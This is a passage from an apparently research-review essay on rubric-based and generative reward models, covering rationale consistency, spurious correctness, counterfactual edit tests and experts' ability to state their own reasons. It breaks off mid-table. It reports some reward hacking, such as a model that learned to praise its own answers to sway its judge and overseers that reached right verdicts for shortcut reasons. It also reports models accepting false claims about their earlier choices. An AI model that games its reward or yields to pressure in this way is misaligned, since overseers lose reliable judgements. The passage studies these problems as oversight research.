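*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to tie the criteria more closely to the answers being judged. A model first chooses the aspects that matter for the question and quotes the relevant parts of the question and each answer. It then writes a short rubric from the differences between the answers, and the system discards the rubric if a judge using it picks the wrong answer. With rubrics from a rubric writer trained on 3,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no extra training averaged 85.8% on three tests, while the strongest existing reward model in the comparison averaged 85.2%.

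Liu and colleagues describe the factors their method finds as causal, which is too strong because the method only checks that a rubric reproduces the label. To show that a factor caused a preference, they would have to change the factor and ask the annotator again. One of their preliminary experiments also gives reason for caution about rubrics in general. They took an existing dataset of model-written rubrics, randomly deleted up to three criteria from each example and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, but it's also possible that the reward model made little use of them.

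### Rubrics that make a judge worse

A poor rubric can mislead a judge that uses it. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested this on pairs of answers in which the worse one had the more attractive style. Models wrote their own rubrics, and GPT-5 rated each from 1 to 5.

| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu3-8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
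| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A typical rubric made little difference to the judges' accuracy, but a bad one lowered the better judge's accuracy to about chance. The gains from good rubrics are probably exaggerated, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A developer who doesn't yet know the right answer can't select rubrics that way.

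Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, trains one model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. For each labelled pair of answers, it generates 16 rubrics and measures how each one changes the judge's margin, log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer). For example, if a rubric raises the judge's probability for the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.7, the margin goes from −0.41 to 0.85. C2 keeps the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one, then trains the rubric writer to prefer the helpful one and the judge to tell them apart. In use, the judge first decides whether a rubric is helpful and judges without it if it isn't.

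Across four tests, this raised the Qwen3-8B judge's average from 74.7% to 78.5%, about what it scored with rubrics from a model four times as large. The Tulu3-8B judge improved only from 55.0% to 58.3%, and would have reached 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics, so learning to distrust bad rubrics evidently doesn't compensate for writing poor ones.

Here, "helpful" means only that a rubric moves the judge towards the recorded label. The model that writes the rubric has already read both answers, so it could pick the one it considers better and then write criteria that favour it. The judge would reach the right verdict, but the criteria would only justify a choice the model had already made.

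### Why a predictive rubric may not contain the expert's reasons

Suppose the hospital asks a language model to explain why the doctor preferred summary B to summary A. The model might propose "doses have a source in the record", "the summary is candid about gaps" or "shorter is better". A judge using any one of these criteria would choose B, so all three would pass Auto-Rubric's check. More labelled pairs would eliminate some of them only if the criteria led to different choices on those pairs, as with support and length in the earlier example.

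When several explanations fit the preference labels equally well, the choice between them depends on which one the language model rates as most plausible. This is often an advantage. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she wanted small classes, not a name early in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no basis for treating either difference as the more likely reason, but a language model would also pick small classes.

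But a language model would make the same guess about a student who chose Brown because her best friend was going there. If the doctor had actually rejected summary A because its layout irritated her, the model would still propose the unsupported dose as her reason, because a good doctor should object to it. Inferred rubrics may therefore make experts look more principled than they are. For example, the model could turn an annotator's preference for long answers into a criterion called "thoroughness".

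Wojtowicz and colleagues partly address this by showing people the inferences. A language model first reads pairs of options, such as two films, and lists reasons someone might choose each. It condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth, and the system matches each dimension to a direction in the numerical representation of the options. The system can then fit a person's choices using only those dimensions instead of 4,096 unnamed numbers. After each choice, it displays what it has inferred in plain words, and the person can remove or change any inference that is wrong.

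In two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than the same number of random dimensions. People's edits improved the predictions further, so they contained information that the choices alone didn't. This is encouraging for combining labels with explanations, though an edit is still only a stated reason. The dimensions also captured less of what matters for an overseer than for a film recommender. They accounted for roughly 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for answers written by language models.

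A hospital could also show the doctor an inferred rubric and ask her to correct it. The codebook study suggests that having her only read and approve the text would be a poor use of her time. She would probably reveal more by judging cases where the candidate criteria lead to different judgments.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even if every criterion is right, the list may be incomplete, and training a model on the score makes this problem worse. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same 9 points as one that doesn't, so training doesn't discourage padding. They also cite a model that learned during training to praise its own answers, with lines such as "The following advice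 is the most relevant". The praise often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

They prove that the error this causes in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Their method, OnlineRubrics, tries to reduce that weight by adding criteria during training. At each step, the model being trained and an earlier version of it answer the same question. The language model o3-mini compares eight pairs of these answers and writes criteria for any important differences that the rubric doesn't cover. OnlineRubrics then removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones for that question.

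Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8 percentage points over training on the human-written rubrics alone. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the better version of OnlineRubrics raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. Much of this gain may come from longer answers, since that version's length-adjusted win rate is 30.4%, compared with 28.0% for human-written rubrics and 28.2% for the model before any of this training.

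OnlineRubrics produced a smaller but more convincing gain on new questions scored only by human-written criteria, where the average rose from 61.0% to 63.2% for everyday questions and from 39.2% to 41.5% for science. The added criteria weren't used in that scoring, so they seem to have helped the model do things people had independently asked for.

No expert approves the new criteria, though, and some could be wrong. In the limewater example, the researchers regret that the rubric gives no credit for the remark "This reaction is specific to CO2", which is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A chemist would probably have caught the error, but a model comparing two confident answers might well have made the remark a criterion. At a hospital, the doctor could review only the proposed criteria that would change the most verdicts, which would take far less time than reviewing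 all of them.

### When the expert's criteria change

A rubric can also be incomplete because the expert hasn't finished deciding what she wants. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after studying nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic evaluations. People work out their criteria partly by grading outputs, even though they need criteria to grade them. If so, no expert can write a complete rubric before seeing the model's outputs.

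The doctor might review 50 summaries before adding her exception for doses fixed by a protocol. Her earlier labels would then reflect an older standard, and an overseer trained on all her labels would get contradictory training on those doses.

Experts' criteria seem to keep changing for a long time. The two experts in the codebook study had revised their categories every week for six months, yet when they then answered a language model's questions, they gave the exercise 7 out of 7 for raising important distinctions they hadn't considered. Once they had agreed on a label, they never revisited it, even if the codebook later changed. A codebook that perfectly described their final standard could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with labels based on an earlier one.

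Netflix keeps revising its guidelines. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 recent explanations, and the system raises an alert if the overseer agrees with the majority much less than a typical rater does. It raised no alerts during a five-week trial, but the reviewers kept finding problems. Some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultures. Others met every must-have criterion and were still confusing. The alert couldn't detect such problems because the raters and the overseer were following the same guidelines, so they could agree while both missed the fault. When a problem recurs, the writing experts change the guidelines, then retune the overseer to match.

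People may change a verdict because they are tired or careless, not because their standard has changed. The hospital could check by mixing some old summaries in with the new ones. If the doctor reverses her verdict only on summaries that involve a protocol, she has probably changed her standard, and the hospital should relabel the other old cases of that kind. If her reversals are scattered, it should keep the rubric and collect more labels. Relabelling would be much easier if the hospital recorded which version of the rubric applied to each label.

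A real change in the doctor's judgement is not always an improvement. After reading 300 summaries that leave out allergies, she might stop noticing the omission or start to see it as normal. If the hospital then updated the rubric to match her recent verdicts, it would be adjusting the overseer to accept the summariser's mistakes.

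## Testing whether an overseer uses the expert's reasons

Even if a hospital keeps its rubric up to date with the doctor's standard, it may not know whether the overseer applies the rubric. A generative reward model writes an assessment before each verdict, so researchers can compare that assessment with the reasons an expert gave for the same case. In two papers from February 2026, researchers turned this comparison into a score and used the score to train overseers.

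### Counting the points an overseer recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, call their measure rationale consistency. They start with HelpSteer3, a public collection of preference labels in which people also explained their choices, and calculate the score in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate points. It keeps points that cite something specific in the answers and drops general remarks. The researchers use only cases with three to seven points.
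2. The overseer reads the same two answers, lists five reasons in order of importance and gives its verdict.
3. Another language model compares each human point with the overseer's reasons and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A vague or contradictory reason gets 0.
4. The researchers pair points with reasons so that the total score is as high as possible, using each reason at most once. They divide the total by the number of human points, then average over all cases.

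The one-to-one rule in step 4 stops an overseer from earning credit for several specific points with a single broad reason.

In one case, a user wanted adverts for "Tips" that told people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The human reviewer preferred answer B and made four points. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B.

| Human reviewer's point | o3-mini | o3 |
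|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

The two models are equally good here if judged only by their verdicts, but o3 recovered three of the four points and o3-mini recovered none. o3-mini credited B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that promised adverts under 100 characters, without checking the adverts' length.

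The last point in the table is a fault in B, the answer the reviewer preferred, so it can't be why she preferred B. Rationale consistency measures the share of her points that the overseer also noticed, but only some of her points decided her verdict.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. o3-mini recovered roughly half as many as o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching. The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing cases with a different group of annotators.

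It is hard to say how bad 40% is, partly because an overseer limited to five reasons can recover at most 71% of a seven-point list. We would also need to know what share of the first reviewer's points a second reviewer would recover. The best models are close to human performance if that share is 45%, but far behind if it is 90%.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Nothing in o3-mini's remarks about emoji suggests such a strategy. An overseer can pick up shortcuts from its labels without intending to deceive.

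### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

Lai and colleagues ask a simpler question about each correct verdict. A grading model reads a reference explanation, picks out the factors that decided the case, and checks whether the overseer's assessment identifies them. If it doesn't, the verdict counts as spuriously correct:

spurious correctness = (correct verdicts with unsound reasons) / (all correct verdicts)

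In one example, someone writes that they froze during a presentation. The overseer correctly picks the more comforting of two replies, but it does so because that reply uses bullet points.

This measure clearly separates RRM-32B from Qwen3-14B, the two overseers whose verdicts were almost equally accurate but whose trained models diverged.

| Test | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B |
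|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues then compared the average performance of each model they had trained using an overseer with the share of HelpSteer3 cases in which that overseer got both the verdict and the reasons right. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone.

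Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. The published figures for the other six overseers give correlations of 0.90 and 0.81. Those six are two models and two retrained versions of each, so neither correlation is precise. Sound reasons probably predict better training, but verdict accuracy is more informative than the original comparison suggests.

The two ways of scoring reasons can also give very different results for the same overseer. GPT-5 is among the strongest models in both papers. It recovers no more than about 40% of the human points in HelpSteer3, but with reasoning turned on it gives unsound reasons for only 12% of its correct verdicts. An assessment can pass Lai and colleagues' check by including the deciding factor, even if it misses everything else the reviewers noticed, so a long assessment that covers many differences has a good chance of passing.

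### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Both teams also used their measures in training. Wang and colleagues reward each of the overseer's judgements with

reward = verdict score × rationale score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. The rationale score is higher when the overseer recovers more of the human's points and lists them earlier. Suppose the doctor made four points, and two of the overseer's five reasons match. If the matches are first and third on the overseer's list, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. R-Align, a stricter method from Lai and colleagues, gives 1 if the verdict and the reasons are both right, and 0 otherwise.

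Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The overseer then gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. An overseer can evidently learn to write the expert's reasons without basing its verdict on them.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also changes what the overseer writes. The overseer lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into a short rubric, applies the rubric to both answers and then gives its verdict. The reward again multiplies a verdict score by a score for matching reference evidence. The reward counts only as many of the overseer's claims as there are items in the reference. Without this limit, the overseer listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, because a longer list has more chances of a match.

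All three teams compared training on labels alone with training on labels and reasons. Chen and colleagues' "before" results come from an overseer that had already learned the format from examples.

| Measure | Before | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points recovered, HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human points recovered, creative writing (Wang and colleagues) | 24% | 17% | 25% |
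| Spurious correctness, 14-billion-parameter overseer (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Spurious correctness, 8-billion-parameter overseer (Lai and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Spurious correctness (Chen and colleagues) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

The three papers define sound reasons differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Training on labels alone usually made the reasons worse, even where it made the verdicts slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with this training. With a reward for reasons, it fell almost to zero. Their explanation is that checking evidence takes work that a reward for verdicts alone doesn't encourage.

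Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts. Wang and colleagues' two overseers averaged 82.9% and 84.6% across two standard tests, compared with 76.8% and 80.3% for the same models trained on labels alone.

Both groups then used their overseers to train other models. The model trained under Wang and colleagues' overseer scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, against 62.0% for the one trained under the label-only overseer. On a set of hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Lai and colleagues found gains of about 2 points across eight tests. But in one of their comparisons, the model trained under the label-only 14-billion-parameter overseer did slightly better than the one trained under the original overseer (59.4 against 59.1), even though label-only training had made the overseer's reasons worse.

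The creative-writing result suggests that an overseer doesn't easily apply the experts' reasons to new kinds of work. Wang and colleagues' training added 12 points on cases like those in the training data but only 1.4 points on creative writing, though it did prevent the decline that label-only training caused. A hospital that trained its overseer on a doctor's comments about medicines therefore can't assume it has learned what the doctor looks for in a discharge plan.

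### Where the reference reasons came from

A comparison with the expert's reasons is only as reliable as the record of those reasons. Wang and colleagues' points come from people, and GPT-5 only splits them up. For HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro merge three people's reviews into one explanation. Their other two tests contain only labels, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote a justification for each label. They instructed it to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference. These justifications are a model's guesses at people's reasons, much like the criteria in an inferred rubric.

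Gemini-3-Pro also graded every overseer in the benchmark, including itself. Its own spurious correctness was 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on the other two tests, the lowest rates in the study. These rates aren't independent evidence of sound judgement, because the same model wrote the references, produced the assessments and graded the match. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well with reasoning switched on, at 11.7% and 12.5% on HelpSteer3, so the metric doesn't simply measure similarity to Gemini.

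People checked Gemini's grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's assessments. Against their grades, Gemini had an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if 60% of the assessments were sound, a grader that approved all of them would score 0.75 at identifying sound ones.

Gemini was too expensive to use during training, so an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, was used for grading instead. On HelpSteer3, 37.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's own correct verdicts came with unsound reasons. It may still be a good grader, since comparing an assessment with a reference is easier than finding the deciding factor unaided. Its grades agreed fairly well with Gemini's.

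Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a case may have several valid reasons, so a strict comparison could penalise a good one. They argue that this rarely matters, because the strongest models nearly always agree with the reference. But strong models may also agree because they learned from similar text. If a doctor rejected a summary for an unusual but valid reason, the comparison might still mark her reason as unsound.

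Chen and colleagues' result has a similar weakness. One Qwen model wrote the reference evidence for training, and another wrote it for the test, using cases in which human annotators agreed. The overseer was also a Qwen model, so some of the fall to 4.6% may reflect it learning to describe differences the way related models do.

### Why a matching reason may not be the operative one

Perfect references would not solve a larger problem, which is that an overseer can give "the dose has no source" as a stock reason while basing its verdict on the summary's length. On summary A, its verdict and reason would both match the doctor's. It would get the full score for rationale consistency, and the reward formula would reinforce the whole judgement, including the preference for short summaries.

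Multiplying the two scores requires the verdict and the reasons to both be right, but not that the verdict depend on the reasons. Training on reasons may still encourage that dependence, because an overseer that has found the unsupported dose can easily use that finding to reach its verdict. But comparing texts can't show whether it did so.

Writing the reasons before the verdict doesn't show that the overseer used them either. Chen and colleagues wanted the rubric to come from the differences between the two answers instead of justifying a choice already made, so they hid the answers from the model that wrote the rubrics for the training examples. But the finished overseer sees both answers and writes everything in one pass, so it could favour one from the start and then list differences that support it.

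A developer could test this by stopping the overseer partway through its assessment, changing "the dose has no source" to "the dose matches the record", and letting it continue. If the overseer still rejects the summary and cites no other problem, the sentence about the dose probably didn't determine the verdict. If the verdict changes, the sentence had some influence, although the overseer may give the sentence less weight when it writes it itself.

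### Changing one feature at a time

The more direct test, introduced earlier with the metoprolol dose, changes the case being judged. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used such a test on reward models that give only a score. A separate language model, the explainer, reads two answers and proposes a feature that might account for the difference in their scores, such as breaking a procedure into ordered steps. The researchers then check the proposal in both directions:

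1. A language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and changes as little else as possible. The score should rise.
2. It removes the feature from the higher-scoring answer. The score should fall.

An explanation passes only if the score moves as predicted both times. To train the explainer, the researchers generated several explanations for each pair and taught it to prefer those that passed. On one reward model, 48.4% of explanations from the best of the trained explainers passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 21.1% of those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

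More than half of the trained explainer's explanations failed, even though it was trained on this exact test. Nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's explanations failed, though they presumably sounded plausible. A doctor who approves an overseer's reason because it sounds sensible may therefore be approving one that would fail the same test.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. One model, for example, seemed to favour padding and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, so they added such features to rejected answers and trained the model to keep preferring the better answer. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the explanations. The targeted data made a larger difference on a second test of bias, where the model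 scored 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on ordinary data.

This test measures what changes a reward model's score, but not whether the same thing would change an expert's judgment. To compare the overseer with the doctor, the hospital would have to show both the same edited cases. If both initially prefer summary B, adding the metoprolol dose to the record should change the verdict, as before, but the other two edits in the table shouldn't.

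| Edit | Doctor | Overseer that checks doses | Overseer that penalises numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "50 mg twice daily" to the record | Switches to A | Switches to A | Stays with B |
| Spell out A's dose as "fifty milligrams" | Stays with B | Stays with B | May switch to A |
| Add the patient's correct age and ward number to B | Stays with B | Stays with B | May switch to A |

The hospital could report how often the overseer and the doctor respond the same way to a few hundred edits. It would need the doctor's actual responses, because her stated reason might not predict them.

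A language model that edits a text to add a dose may also lengthen a sentence or smooth its style, and the edit can mislead if the overseer responds to those changes. Developers can reduce this problem by rewriting both versions, so that rewriting affects the length and style of both. He et al. attribute a double-rewriting method of this kind to earlier work.

A small change in score may not affect the verdict. If summary A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.0, and removing a feature lowers A to 2.9, the explanation passes that half of the test even though A would still win.

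A verdict can also have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a summary contains an invented dose and omits a serious allergy. Either fault is enough to reject the summary, so correcting only one doesn't change the verdict. A developer who tried one edit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered. She would need to correct both, then put each one back separately.

Finally, as with choosing which pairs to compare, these tests cover only the features that somebody thought to change.

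### Letting people correct the explanation

Researchers checked learners' reasons before generative reward models existed. In explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019, the program picks a case, predicts the answer and shows which features led to its prediction. The person can then correct the features as well as the answer. For example, a doctor might agree that a summary is bad but mark the summary's length as irrelevant. The developer could turn her correction into training data by making versions of the summary with different lengths, all labeled bad.

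Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, identified a weakness in this approach. The program usually requests feedback on cases where its confidence is low, so the person never sees its high-confidence mistakes. The explanations she does see may all be reasonable, so she comes to trust the program too much. They call this narrative bias and define it as the program's average error on the cases it showed minus its true average error. If an overseer is wrong on 5% of the cases it shows the doctor and 20% of all cases, the narrative bias is −15 percentage points.

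In one experiment, the examples of one class lay in 25 separate clusters. After 140 questions, a conventional learner was still querying examples from the clusters it had already found and had missed the others. An alternative method summarises the whole classifier as a short list of rules, usually 5 to 30. The person looks for a wrong rule and supplies a case that contradicts it. With this method, the learner found most of the clusters.

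The supervisors in these experiments were simulated, and a real doctor might not recognise a wrong rule as reliably. The rules were also a simplified copy of the classifier and didn't always match its predictions. Popordanoska and colleagues accept that reading the rules takes more effort than answering questions, and suggest alternating between the two. A hospital could similarly let the doctor search for the overseer's mistakes herself, as well as reviewing the cases it flags as uncertain.

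### When rationales add little

Collecting reasons doesn't guarantee a better learner. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models on Chinese language tasks, such as identifying a writer's stance on an issue. Another model wrote the rationales. The table shows average accuracy on tasks the models had trained on, when they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

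| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rationale after the label | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Labels and rationales as separate examples | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Separate examples, with separately averaged losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Training the model to give its rationale before the label also worked less well than training on labels alone. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the same problem that affects training on written reviews: the loss counts every word equally, so the label contributes little to it. Averaging the rationale and label losses separately fixes this, but the gain for the larger models is under half a percentage point.

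Rationales helped the smallest model much more on unfamiliar tasks. Its accuracy on linguistic tasks it had never trained on was 41.1% with rationales and 26.9% with labels alone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 53.2% and 52.4%. These tasks have short, fairly clear answers, so an overseer of long medical summaries might benefit more from rationales.

In the robotics paper *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 350 pairs of simulated journeys and tag each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". One reward model learned only from the choices, and another also learned to predict the tags. The researchers then tried adding regularisation, which penalises rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one step to the next. They tested two weights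 for the learned reward, and these are the results at the higher one.

| Training of the reward model | Robot reached its goal | People preferred its route |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reason tags | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reason tags improved on preferences alone, and the improvement was clear in the blind comparison of routes. But regularisation did better than the tags and required no reasons. Combining the two kept the robot furthest from obstacles, which is some evidence that the tags taught it about safe clearance. The study was small, and only three people judged the routes.

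The model's design doesn't ensure that it learns why people prefer a route, although Nayak and colleagues describe it as doing so. It predicts the reward and the tags as separate outputs. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the route, but nothing makes the reward depend on the predicted tag. The model could correctly predict "safe clearance" for a route and still predict a high reward because the route is short.

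## Whether experts can state their own reasons

Comparing an overseer's reasons with a doctor's is useful only if the doctor's account of her reasons is roughly true. She can nearly always give an account, but psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether such accounts describe what influenced a decision or are plausible guesses that the person sincerely believes.

### Influences that people didn't notice

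Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case for doubting that people can state their own reasons. In one of their experiments, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, then explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked.

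People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had made the extract more moving. Students who saw the description only afterwards made similar predictions about its effect.

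Nisbett and Wilson argued that both groups were drawing on general beliefs about what makes a text moving. On this account, people explain their own behaviour by picking a plausible cause, so they are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If an unsupported dose made the doctor reject summary A, she will probably say so, but she might also mention the dose if she rejected the summary because it was on the left of her screen.

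Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also left open whether people would do better if told beforehand to pay attention to their thinking.

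Other psychologists thought this too pessimistic. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between pairs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

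Wu tested it on preference labelling. Each of 50 crowd workers compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed the worker a single answer on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per worker, it was actually the answer they had rejected. The workers pointed out 18 of these 200 swaps (9%).

One worker had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

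The 91% figure makes such invented reasons sound more common than they were.

| What the worker wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this wasn't the chosen answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the rejected answer on the page | 21% |
| Reasons that fit the answer the worker had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected answer. More gave reasons for the original choice, perhaps because the worker remembered those reasons and barely read the page. Some workers may have noticed a swap and kept quiet, since nine who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

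The workers weren't experts, and the answers were unfamiliar text they had little reason to care about. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of their preferences were probably weak. They also couldn't see the two answers together while explaining their choice. A doctor who had just searched a record for a metoprolol dose would be much more likely to notice if the page showed the wrong summary.

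The swaps also happened after the workers had clicked, so an ordinary labelling system would have saved the label they chose. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rationales than about labels. It suggests that a person can write a sincere rationale for whichever verdict is on the screen.

This could cause trouble when a hospital's records are wrong. Suppose a software fault reverses some of the doctor's saved verdicts and the hospital later asks her to explain them. She might defend a verdict she never gave. Wu cites a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that affected the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples and went unnoticed for months. Wu also cites experiments in which swapping people's choices changed what they preferred later. The hospital would do better to hide the saved verdict and ask the doctor to judge the case again.

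Wu also calmly but falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the rest accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But the models could reread their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, and the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Most of these models were smaller or older than the leading ones of 2026, but developers should still be cautious about asking an overseer to justify a verdict after the fact.

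### What reversed labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two reward models on it, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu tested them on unaltered pairs, measuring accuracy and the reward margin, which is how far the preferred answer's score exceeds the rejected one's, on average.

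The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy barely moved over the same range. This looks alarming, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts much of it. Suppose doctors choose the better of two summaries 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2. If a share *s* of the labels is reversed at random, the better summary wins in this proportion of them:

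0.88 × (1 − *s*) + 0.12 × *s*

| Labels reversed | Better summary wins | Lead that fits these labels | Fall in accuracy of Wu's smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.0 | |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 65% | 0.6 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The better summary scores higher until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which summary scores higher, so it can stay high while the gap between the scores shrinks. This matters because a smaller gap gives a summariser trained on the scores less extra reward for writing the better summary. If the errors are random, though, a developer could partly compensate by scaling up the scores.

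Reversing labels changed which answers the model preferred, as well as the size of its scores. The smaller model disagreed with the model trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were reversed, and on 20% when 30% were reversed. Some of these disagreements would probably occur between any two training runs. Reversing half the labels left no information in them about people's preferences, but the model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Wu used this model to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The winning score rose with the number of candidates, but a reward model trained on clean labels rated the winners no better than answers picked at random.

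It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest 30%. Doctors are presumably also more likely to mislabel close pairs, so a hospital that can get a second opinion on only some labels should probably start with the close pairs.

### People who could report their weights

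The strongest recent evidence that people do know their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, using a table that described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

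The researchers then estimated each person's weights from the choices alone and compared them with the person's ratings. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute, and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum.

Around half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute. Their task was easy because they only had to name it, so the table includes the average correlations without them. In two further studies, the researchers showed a person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' figures here are calculated from the published differences.

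| Choices | Everyone who chose | Without single-attribute users | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
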